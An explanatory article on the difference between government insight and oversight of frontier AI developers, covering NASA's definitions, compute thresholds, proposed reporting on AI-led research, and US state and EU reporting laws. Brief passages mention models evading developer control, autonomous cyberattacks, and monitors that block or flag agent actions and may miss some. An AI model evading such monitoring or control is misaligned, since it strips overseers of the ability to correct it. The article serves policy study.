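# Government insight and government oversight of AI development

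## What insight and oversight mean, and where the distinction comes from

Government insight and government oversight are two relations a state can have with companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. Suppose a company trains a new AI model, and its own tests show that the model can break into computer networks. If the company must give those results to a government agency but can release the model whenever it likes, the agency has insight. If the agency can also block the release until the company has dealt with the problem, it has oversight.

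Insight is a government's ability to see and understand AI development, without the power to change it. Oversight is insight plus the authority to set conditions, require changes, refuse approval or order a stop. In an insight-only regime, developers report to the government or let its staff in, but do not need its permission.

Insight requires understanding information as well as seeing it. An agency that receives hundreds of pages of test results but employs nobody who can interpret them has very little insight. Oversight depends on authority, so an agency that could stop a release has oversight even if it has never stopped one. The value of such oversight is open to question.

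### The vocabulary of AI development

In this field, a developer is a company that builds AI models, not one of the far more numerous companies that build products on other companies' models. A model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers produce these numbers through a training run rather than writing them by hand. During the run, thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text and other data, often for months, and gradually adjust the numbers until the model predicts the data well. Further training then enables the model to hold a conversation, write software or carry out tasks.

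A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The set of frontier models changes quickly. GPT-4 was a frontier model when the American company OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is now far behind the frontier. Laws that use the term must set a boundary, and they do so in different ways.

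An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluators might check whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in software, or whether it refuses to help with a crime. In red-teaming, one kind of evaluation, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

After a training run ends, the developer evaluates the model and often uses it internally before releasing it to the public, if it releases it at all. A government that follows only public releases therefore learns of a model no sooner than the public does. In *Sam Altman on What Makes Him ‘Super Nervous’ About AI*, an interview for New York Magazine (Swisher, 2023), OpenAI's chief executive said it had become something of an open secret in Silicon Valley that GPT-4 was finished long before its release, and that OpenAI had spent many months getting its models ready.

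The same interview helps to explain why governments start outside AI development. Altman thought that in a well-functioning society the work would have been a government project, and said that OpenAI had approached the government without success. Because private companies do the work instead, the state doesn't have the access to files that it would have if it ran the laboratory. It has to request access, buy it or require it by law.

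### Insight as one part of a control system

A model from the study of regulation makes the difference between insight and oversight precise. *The Government of Risk* (2001), by Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, asks why governments regulate some risks aggressively and others only modestly. It compares nine British regimes, including those for dangerous dogs, radon gas in homes, benzene from car exhausts and pesticide residues in drinking water. As Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) sets out, the book divides control into three components: information gathering, standard setting and behaviour modification. It then examines each component against the regime's context (the type of risk, public attitudes, organised interests) and its size, structure and style. An article in Risk&Regulation (2006) describes such regimes as control systems for setting and achieving a society's goals.

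Central heating has the same parts. A thermometer measures the temperature, someone chooses the temperature they want, and a switch turns on the boiler when the reading falls below it. Without the boiler, the thermometer would still give accurate readings, but the room would stay cold.

Oversight combines information gathering, standard-setting and behaviour modification, while insight is information gathering alone. For AI, information gathering would include notices that a large training run has begun, evaluation results and inspectors' visits. A standard might be that a model must not give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Behaviour modification is whatever brings the developer into line with the standard, such as refusing approval, ordering the developer to add safeguards or fining it for releasing the model anyway.

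Real arrangements are less tidy. A government may publish recommended safety thresholds that developers are free to ignore. This sets a standard of sorts, but developers still need no permission, so the regime remains insight-only. Conversely, an agency may be able to block a release without ever having written down its grounds for doing so. It has oversight, but it sets its standards one decision at a time, so developers have to guess what it will allow. Different parties can also hold different components. A company may write its own safety rules and decide for itself whether it has met them, while the government only reads the results.

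Gathering information also has effects of its own. A developer that knows an agency will read its evaluations may run them more carefully. The agency changes too, as happened in Britain with the regime for released sex offenders, one of six British regimes that Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied in *Risk regulation under pressure*. Before the 1990s the state had no duty to collect systematic information on where released sex offenders lived. The Sex Offenders Act 1997 required the police to record the names and addresses of those who had offended against children.

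The register potentially made the police and probation services easier to blame if a registered man offended again, because they had known where he was. Hood and Rothstein found that the agencies began to share decisions, which improved the flow of information but also spread the responsibility if something went wrong. The agencies also adopted written checklists for assessing risk. These were meant to direct scarce resources, but many of the officials interviewed noted that they also let staff defend themselves by showing they had followed procedure.

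The parallel with AI is imperfect, since the British police had their own powers to act on what they knew. But it suggests that an AI agency with only insight would share the blame for a disaster it had read about in advance and could not have prevented. Such an agency would also have reasons to seek further powers, or to avoid learning too much.

The register also shows how insight differs from transparency. The British authorities spent considerable resources on keeping it from the public, while some American states opened theirs. Insight concerns what a government can see, and whether to let anyone else see it is a separate decision. In AI, insight and transparency can conflict sharply because the information may include trade secrets or instructions for an attack.

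### The distinction enters AI policy

In February 2023 OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement about how it meant to approach artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. One paragraph contained a list of checks that OpenAI thought important for companies like itself:

- Developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems.
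- At some point, they might need independent review before starting to train a system, and the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power they use.
- There should be public standards for when to stop a training run, when a model is safe to release and when to withdraw one from use.
- Major world governments should have insight about training runs above a certain scale.

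The word "insight" appears only in the last item, and insight is the only thing in the list that OpenAI assigned to governments. OpenAI did not say who would write or enforce the public standards, and it described the limit on computing power as something for developers to agree to. In Hood and colleagues' terms, governments would get the information, but OpenAI did not say who would run the rest of the control system.

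OpenAI expected regulation. It argued that releasing successively stronger models gave policymakers time to understand what was happening and make rules, and it said that the world's institutions would need more capability and experience before they could make complex decisions about AGI. So the company saw public release as a way to inform governments too. But governments can't learn this way about a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

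Altman went further a month later. Kara Swisher, a journalist who has covered Silicon Valley since the early days of the web, asked him what regulation America needed. What he wanted "immediately", he told Swisher, was "much more insight into what companies like ours are doing", at a minimum for companies training above a certain level of capability. He then listed what the government could see:

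- the capabilities of the latest models, "released or not"
- the company's internal audit procedures and the external audits it uses
- how it collects its data
- how it red-teams its systems
- what it expects to happen next, a forecast he admitted might be totally wrong
- its internal road-map documents when it starts a big training run

This request is much broader than the sentence in OpenAI's statement. It covers the company's methods and plans as well as its products, and some of the requested items exist before the model does. The two versions also use different thresholds. OpenAI referred to the scale of a training run, which a developer knows before the run begins. Altman referred to capability, which is closer to what a government cares about, but nobody knows it for certain until someone has built and tested the model.

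Swisher mentioned the investor Reid Hoffman's suggestion of a blue-ribbon panel from which officials could learn. Altman did not object to panels, but said he meant "government auditors sitting in our buildings". An auditor on site can ask for documents beyond those a company chooses to present to a panel.

Altman said oversight would come after insight, because good regulation takes a long time to develop. Once information was flowing, governments "can figure out how they want to have oversight". When asked about Congressman Ted Lieu's idea of a dedicated agency, he also said that efforts to build something like AGI probably did need a new global regulator, while existing bodies such as the Food and Drug Administration could handle uses of AI in their own fields. His position on licensing has since changed.

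Altman stood to benefit from the sequence he proposed, because a developer that reports to a government but does not need its permission keeps control of its own release dates, and oversight might not begin for a long time. But he was also offering to show the government road maps and unreleased models, which a company in a competitive market would least like to show anybody. Critics were attacking OpenAI at the time for its secrecy, which the company attributed to competition and safety.

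Shortly before this exchange, Altman and Swisher had discussed the recent collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Altman asked what bank regulators were doing if they could not catch a case like that. Swisher answered that they had caught it and given warnings, but nothing came of them. Altman replied that the regulators could have taken the bank over six months earlier. On that account, the bank failed even though regulators had both the information and the authority to step in, because oversight also depends on someone deciding to use that authority.

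### NASA's version

NASA has for years used the same two words, with formal definitions, in its dealings with contractors. Neither OpenAI's statement nor Altman's interview mentions NASA, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. NASA's usage is still a helpful comparison because the agency had to spell out what each word requires of a supplier.

In a glossary of safety and mission assurance terms, NASA (2018) defined insight as a "surveillance mode requiring the monitoring of acquirer-identified metrics and contracted milestones". The acquirer is the customer, in this case NASA. NASA described insight as a continuum, from reading quarterly reports at the low end to surveys and reviews at the high end.

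The software engineering handbook of NASA turns this into duties. At a minimum, a software supplier must let the agency do five things:

- monitor how the components come together into a working system
- review whether the supplier's checks on its own work are adequate
- review the studies in which the supplier weighed one design against another
- audit the development process
- sit in on software reviews and technical meetings

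At its most intense, insight includes watching development and testing as they happen. According to the handbook, attending meetings is useful because the discussion there often conveys the design and its problems better than monthly or quarterly reports do. Altman prefers auditors in the building to a panel for much the same reason.

According to the handbook, oversight implies "a more active supervision of a contractor's processes and decision making". The oversight activities it lists include binding reviews, seats on review boards and procedures for handling comments and assigned actions. Through these, the customer takes part in the supplier's decisions rather than only watching them. NASA's glossary also describes a pure approval power, though it doesn't call it oversight. Before a spacecraft first carries a crew, the programme must obtain a human-rating certification, which is the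 agency head's documented authorisation to operate the craft for defined missions within set limits.

NASA's experience with insight and oversight applies only partly to AI, because NASA is the customer. It writes the requirements and signs the contract, and the handbook's stated reason for insight is that it lets NASA spot problems early and take corrective action. Even when NASA limits itself to insight on a project, the contract sets standards and provides a way to enforce them. A government that receives reports from an AI developer generally has no such contract, so an insight-only regime in AI gives it less ability to enforce standards or correct problems than NASA has.

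### Four questions for telling regimes apart

Most writers use "oversight" more loosely than NASA's handbook does. When a congressional committee questions a chief executive, the session is called an oversight hearing, even if the committee can only publish the transcript afterwards. Journalists and officials apply the word to government testing of AI models, whether or not the tester can act on a bad result. Hood and Rothstein themselves write of companies that run their own controls under the "general oversight" of regulators. These uses are all correct English, but they make the label on a law or an agency a poor guide to what the government can do, and four questions are a better guide.

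A developer that shares its evaluations voluntarily can stop sharing them, perhaps just when the results become alarming. Requiring disclosure makes insight more dependable but does not amount to oversight.

Government insight can range from a published summary of a finished model to daily access to unreleased ones. Timing also matters, because a report that arrives after a model's release can inform only later decisions.

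The two kinds of regime differ most in who decides on release. Release here stands for a wider set of decisions, including whether to start a training run, use a model inside the company or withdraw one from the market. Whoever has the legal power to decide may not be the one who decides in practice. A government that buys a great deal from a developer can sometimes get a delay just by asking, although the decision is still formally the developer's.

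Whether a penalty shows that a government has insight or oversight depends on what the developer refused to do. A government that can only fine companies for withholding reports has insight alone, however large the fine, because a company could avoid it by reporting a dangerous model and then release that model the next day. The government has oversight if it can penalize a company for releasing a model against an order.

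Applied to the arrangements described above, the questions give these answers:

| Arrangement | Is disclosure compulsory? | What does the government see? | Who decides on release or use? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement, February 2023 | OpenAI did not say | Training runs above a certain scale | The developer, after an independent audit | OpenAI did not say |
| Altman's proposal to Swisher, March 2023 | Altman did not say | Capabilities, audits, data collection, red-teaming, forecasts and road maps | The developer, until governments work out a form of oversight | Altman did not say |
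| Insight at NASA | Yes, under the contract | Metrics, milestones, tests, design studies and meetings | The contract governs what NASA accepts | The supplier is in breach of its contract |
| Human-rating certification at NASA | Yes, as part of certification | Evidence that the craft can carry a crew safely | The head of NASA | The craft does not fly with a crew |

The two rows on AI have large gaps. As of early 2023, OpenAI and its chief executive had said a good deal about what governments should see, but almost nothing about whether a developer could decline to show it.

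## What a government needs to know about AI development

A company that builds a frontier model produces records at every stage, from chip orders to accident reports, and no agency could read them all. A record is worth collecting if it could change a government's decision. Even a government with no power over the model can decide to warn hospitals about a new kind of cyberattack, hire specialists, help a company guard its data centre or write a law.

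### From chips to accidents

The earliest evidence of a large training run is physical, because the developer must arrange tens of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity long before training starts. A government that knows who controls the chips knows which companies could train a frontier model, and so which ones to question. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report their computing clusters as well as their development work, according to Insurance Journal (2024). But an inventory of chips is a poor guide to what a company is doing, because a data centre running existing models for customers looks much like one training a new model, and a developer can rent chips from somebody else.

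With a few months' notice of a training run, an agency can arrange for testers and ask about security before there is a model to steal. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that such a notice cover the model's design, the computing power, the data and how the developer filters it, and what the training rewards the model for. But the notice describes only a plan. Runs fail and restart, and nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do.

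Evaluations during and after training give better evidence of ability. If they show that a model can find flaws in widely used software, the government can press the software's makers to fix them before the model goes on sale. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little time to think or none of the tools that customers will later attach to it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that experts do not agree on how to test for several of the abilities that worry governments most, including self-improvement and help with biological weapons.

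A government that knows a company is using a finished model internally, for example to write code and run experiments, can send testers or prepare defences before the model is released. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models could do. They asked for more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment. But knowing only that a model is in internal use can mislead, because that could mean a dozen researchers asking it questions or thousands of copies changing the company's software on their own. An agency would also need to know what the model has access to and who checks its work.

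Safeguards keep a model from doing harm, for example by training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Security measures keep thieves from copying it. Information about both could help officials decide whether a company needs protection from foreign spies, or whether to allow the model in government systems. But an agency may mistake a company's written policies for what the company actually does. Kolt and colleagues therefore want developers to report when their procedures failed or were never adopted.

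At release, a government needs to know who can use the model, for what, and whether they can download it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. With figures on usage, the government could see which of its other regulators, such as those for medicine or finance, should prepare. These figures go out of date quickly. The test results that a developer publishes on release day do too, because developers keep changing models that are already on sale.

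An agency that receives reports of accidents and misuse can warn other developers whose models may have the same fault. The AI Incident Database, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI set up, held more than 2,000 reports by 2024, but Kolt and colleagues point out that it covers only tangible harms from systems already in use and leaves out near misses. A rising count is also ambiguous, because the company that looks hardest for problems may file the most reports.

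### Public measurement and confidential reporting

Some of this information is already public. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic argued that governments should make far better use of it. They wanted governments to measure AI continuously, with their own staff and tools, so that officials could see how it was changing as well as its current state.

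Whittlestone and Clark used facial recognition as one example. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found that they worked significantly better for some demographic groups than for others. Whittlestone and Clark proposed running tests like this continuously. Officials would notice if an updated product got worse, and companies would try to avoid an embarrassing result. Governments would also track research papers, benchmark scores, and the money, data and computing power going into the field, which might give earlier warning than the products.

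They ruled out privileged access for governments, which would study what an ordinary customer could buy and would not ask for a company's internal intellectual property. They did allow that industry and government might privately share information about emerging security threats.

Their reasons were largely practical. Governments were learning about AI slowly, by convening experts when a problem came up. AI researchers already published a great deal, and a government that did its own measuring would end up employing people who understood the technology. Without such a system, they predicted, unpleasant surprises would lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

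The plan needs few new legal powers and doesn't require companies to reveal trade secrets, which also suited Clark's employer. It works well for products on sale, but an ordinary customer knows nothing about a model that is still in training. For frontier models, the plan relied on developers continuing to publish, and they became more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor the amount of computation used in training.

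Developers have the best information about their own models, so Kolt and colleagues, several of whom did the work at Google DeepMind, propose that developers report it in confidence. The reporting is meant to make everyone concerned more aware of the risks, push developers towards safer practices, and give policymakers enough information to regulate well. Aviation regulators can already inspect new aircraft technology, and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. By contrast, early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models.

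In Kolt and colleagues' proposal, who receives a report depends on what is in it. Only governments would receive commercially sensitive information about how developers build and use their models. Information about risks, accidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that submit reports themselves. This condition gives companies a reason to join and stops those that don't report from collecting others' safety research. Kolt and colleagues admit that the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions reliably is a safeguard that competitors would also want for commercial reasons.

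Confidential reporting requires more of a government than public measurement does. The agency that receives the reports must be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, act on it and stay independent. Confidential reporting also depends on what the developer chooses to write down. Public measurement can help because the agency can test the product on sale and compare the results with the developer's report.

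### Counting the operations

A reporting duty needs a rule for who must report. Legislators have often chosen a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the duty applies.

Estimating that amount takes two numbers. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, each typically a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. This gives:

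training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. It needs 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations. With half the parameters and the same data, it needs 6 × 10^25. The EU draws its line at 10^25 and the main American rules at 10^26, so the smaller model is above the European threshold and below the American one. (Some designs use only part of the model for each token, in which case the formula counts only the parameters in use.)

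The same arithmetic shows how long a training run would take on a given number of chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would finish the larger run in about 35 days, while 20,000 would need nearly six months. An agency that knows how many chips a company has can therefore check whether the company's account of a training run is plausible.

The threshold is less good at identifying dangerous models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) wrote that they knew of no research showing that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to be capable of catastrophe. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, had used the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. That month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason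 through a question before answering. o1 does better the longer it thinks, but this computation happens after training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

Efficiency gains cause a similar problem. If a better method halves the computation needed for a given level of ability, a developer can match the one-trillion-parameter model with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold. The same number of operations can also matter more in some fields than in others, which President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, implicitly took into account. Its general reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on genetic sequences it was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

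Adding up training computation is also harder than applying the formula, which covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining once accounted for about 99% of the total, but by mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20%, and many expected that share to grow. If pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 operations and the later stages make up 20% of the total, the total is 9 × 10^25 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1 × 10^26. The developer then has to report only if the law counts the later stages. A law must also specify whether to count failed attempts and the computation that produces artificial training data, since a company near the reporting threshold has an incentive to exclude whatever it can.

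Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a better property of models to use instead. A rough threshold is also easier to defend for reporting than for licensing, because a developer that has to report a harmless model loses only some time. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake than flagging a harmless one, and it becomes the more likely of the two as training gets more efficient.

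### Models or companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate AI companies than individual models. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, whatever the size of its models. They estimated that five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change too fast for product-specific rules.

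A law of this kind would cover small but capable models, products that combine several models with other software, and problems that don't belong to any one model, such as the theft of secret algorithms or sabotage by an employee. Dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a duty that begins only once a model has proved dangerous may begin too late. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) also recommends choosing developers rather than models for government review, because a system's capabilities now come from a combination of models, added software and computing power.

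The obvious weakness of a financial threshold is that it can miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build something dangerous. It also matters whether the law measures revenue or spending. New York's law applies some of its duties only to developers that have both a model above 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A start-up with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model without having any revenue, but a spending threshold would cover it.

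Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an August blueprint for federal law, combines the two approaches. It would cover a developer that has begun training a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Requiring both keeps small firms out. But a rich company whose best models stay under 10^26 would not be covered, which is the case that worried Ball and Ramakrishnan. The group calls computation an imperfect proxy. It wants the regulator to review the figure on a fixed schedule and eventually to define frontier models by what they can do.

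### AI that does AI research

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case in which a developer uses a large model covered by the law to discover a more efficient design, then trains a powerful successor that stays below the law's threshold. Any threshold that applies to single models would have this problem. To anticipate such a case, a government would need to know how much of a company's research its AI is doing.

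Proposals to require that information multiplied in 2026. In October Americans for Responsible Innovation put forward a framework that would make firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). The group's August blueprint had already explained how such a duty could work. It gives three reasons for singling out AI-led research:

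- Faster research could speed up every other risk, from cyberattacks to biological weapons, until standards and inspections can't keep up.
- Human supervision shrinks as automation grows, so the need for disclosure rises just as the opportunity to set it up is closing.
- The evidence would help settle whether automated research accelerates without limit or stalls.

Experts disagree on the last point. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see the early stages of a loop in which AI builds better AI, and others who see fairly ordinary tools in work that people still direct. A government has to plan differently for each possibility. If research is speeding up sharply, a safety standard that officials revise once a year may be out of date for most of the year.

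The blueprint adapts the timetable on which American companies report to their investors. Developers would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. They would report figures that an inspector can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research and the share of the AI's output that a human examines. Developers' own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's work the AI has done, would only supplement these. Most of the filings would stay confidential. A developer could face a penalty for lying but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This reporting by itself would give the government only insight, but the blueprint combines it with binding standards and an emergency power to halt development.

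Anthropic has already published figures of this kind about itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports the company's estimate that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. The figure was below 1% in February.

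*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of the work from a general instruction and a human only supervises. None of the work reached full autonomy, but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it. The ratings could reflect any blind spots Claude has about its own work, and dividing the tasks differently might change the percentages.

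The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If it were a share of working hours, and Claude did that part instantly while nothing else changed, the other 74% would take as long as before and the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). In practice, Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and it doesn't finish anything instantly. In its risk report for August, covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic estimated that the research was going significantly faster than it would without AI, but not yet twice as fast.

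A government would want to know how good an AI's judgement is, as well as how much work it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score against the human rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% the following April.

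The figures on supervision may be more useful to a regulator. Anthropic examined more than a billion decisions by its agents in August and found that its live monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reported. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human. Those numbers could mean that the agents rarely do anything worrying, or that the monitors miss a lot. An inspector could find out which by checking a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

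Anthropic chose these measures itself, and other developers may define "leads" differently, which would make comparisons between companies unreliable. A bill in Congress, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would give the job of tracking AI-led research to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name.) According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, federal evaluators could request developers' internal figures and the methods behind them. That would make companies easier to compare, but officials would have to know what to ask for, whereas under the August blueprint the figures would arrive every quarter.

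## Laws that require developers to report

A law that requires developers to share information must specify who has to file, what they have to file and when, which office receives the filings, who else may read them, and the penalties for not filing or for lying. The US federal government, three US states and the European Union have each made different choices on these points.

### The federal order of 2023

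President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to report, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets a president direct private industry to meet defence needs. The act also lets the government demand information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey industries that supply the armed forces.

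The order applied to any company that was training, or intended to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), how it protected them from theft, and how the model had done in red-team tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun to compel these reports.

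That September the department proposed a rule that would make the reporting quarterly. A company would notify the department of any training run above the threshold that it had under way or planned to start within six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The department expected no more than 15 companies to qualify.

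Under the Defense Production Act, wilfully refusing to provide information carried a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. But the department could not have made a company change or hold back a model because of its answers, so this was insight without oversight. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The order's threshold remains in state law in Illinois, as the law firm McDermott pointed out in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and in California and New York.

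### California's SB 53

California first attempted oversight with SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He then convened a working group to design a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The outcome was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had dropped safety and liability provisions from SB 53 after technology companies lobbied against them.

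SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later stages of training as well as the original run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

A large developer must publish a framework, a document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

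- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human supervision.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company secures unreleased models and how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively internally. But the company decides what counts as too dangerous and what to do about it.

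A developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new model. A smaller frontier developer's report need only contain a website address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Only large developers must report on risks, by summarizing their risk assessments and the results and stating how far outside evaluators took part.

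Under SB 53, two kinds of report go to the state instead of the public. For one of them, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They send it every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. This is the law's only regular filing from which officials can learn about a model before its release.

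A frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

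SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a serious danger or a breach of the statute, or make them sign contracts that forbid such reports. This gives the state a source of information that the company doesn't control.

A large developer that fails to file, makes a materially false statement or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The fines apply only to large developers, so they leave out a start-up that trains a model above the threshold but earns less than $500 million, even though it must also report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois copied this gap.

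### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also began as a bill that went beyond reporting. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only if legislators amended it. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes most of its definitions from SB 53, removes the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

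New York's reporting duties are somewhat stricter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days. A developer also needs New York's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months. New York requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, a phrase that California's law does not include.

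The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's regulator of banks and insurers. The office can write rules requiring further information, such as a follow-up report after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53.

In 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The act's fines match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish frameworks and start annual audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

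The main addition is an annual audit. A large developer must hire an outside auditor with no financial interest in it, and may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the company can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. A company with a weak framework could pass, because the auditor doesn't judge whether the company's models are safe.

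The state also learns less than the auditor. The company must send officials a copy of the audit report but may redact it first. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that too.

New York and Illinois both prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. Unlike a licensing system, the statutes do not allow officials to reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the company's unpaid share of the cost of running the programme.

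### The European Union's notification duty

The EU's AI Act can require developers to report a model before they finish training it. If a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers book their computing power in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. They can argue in the notification that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

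The three American states impose no equivalent duty. Even a company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, twice their threshold, would not have to notify them.

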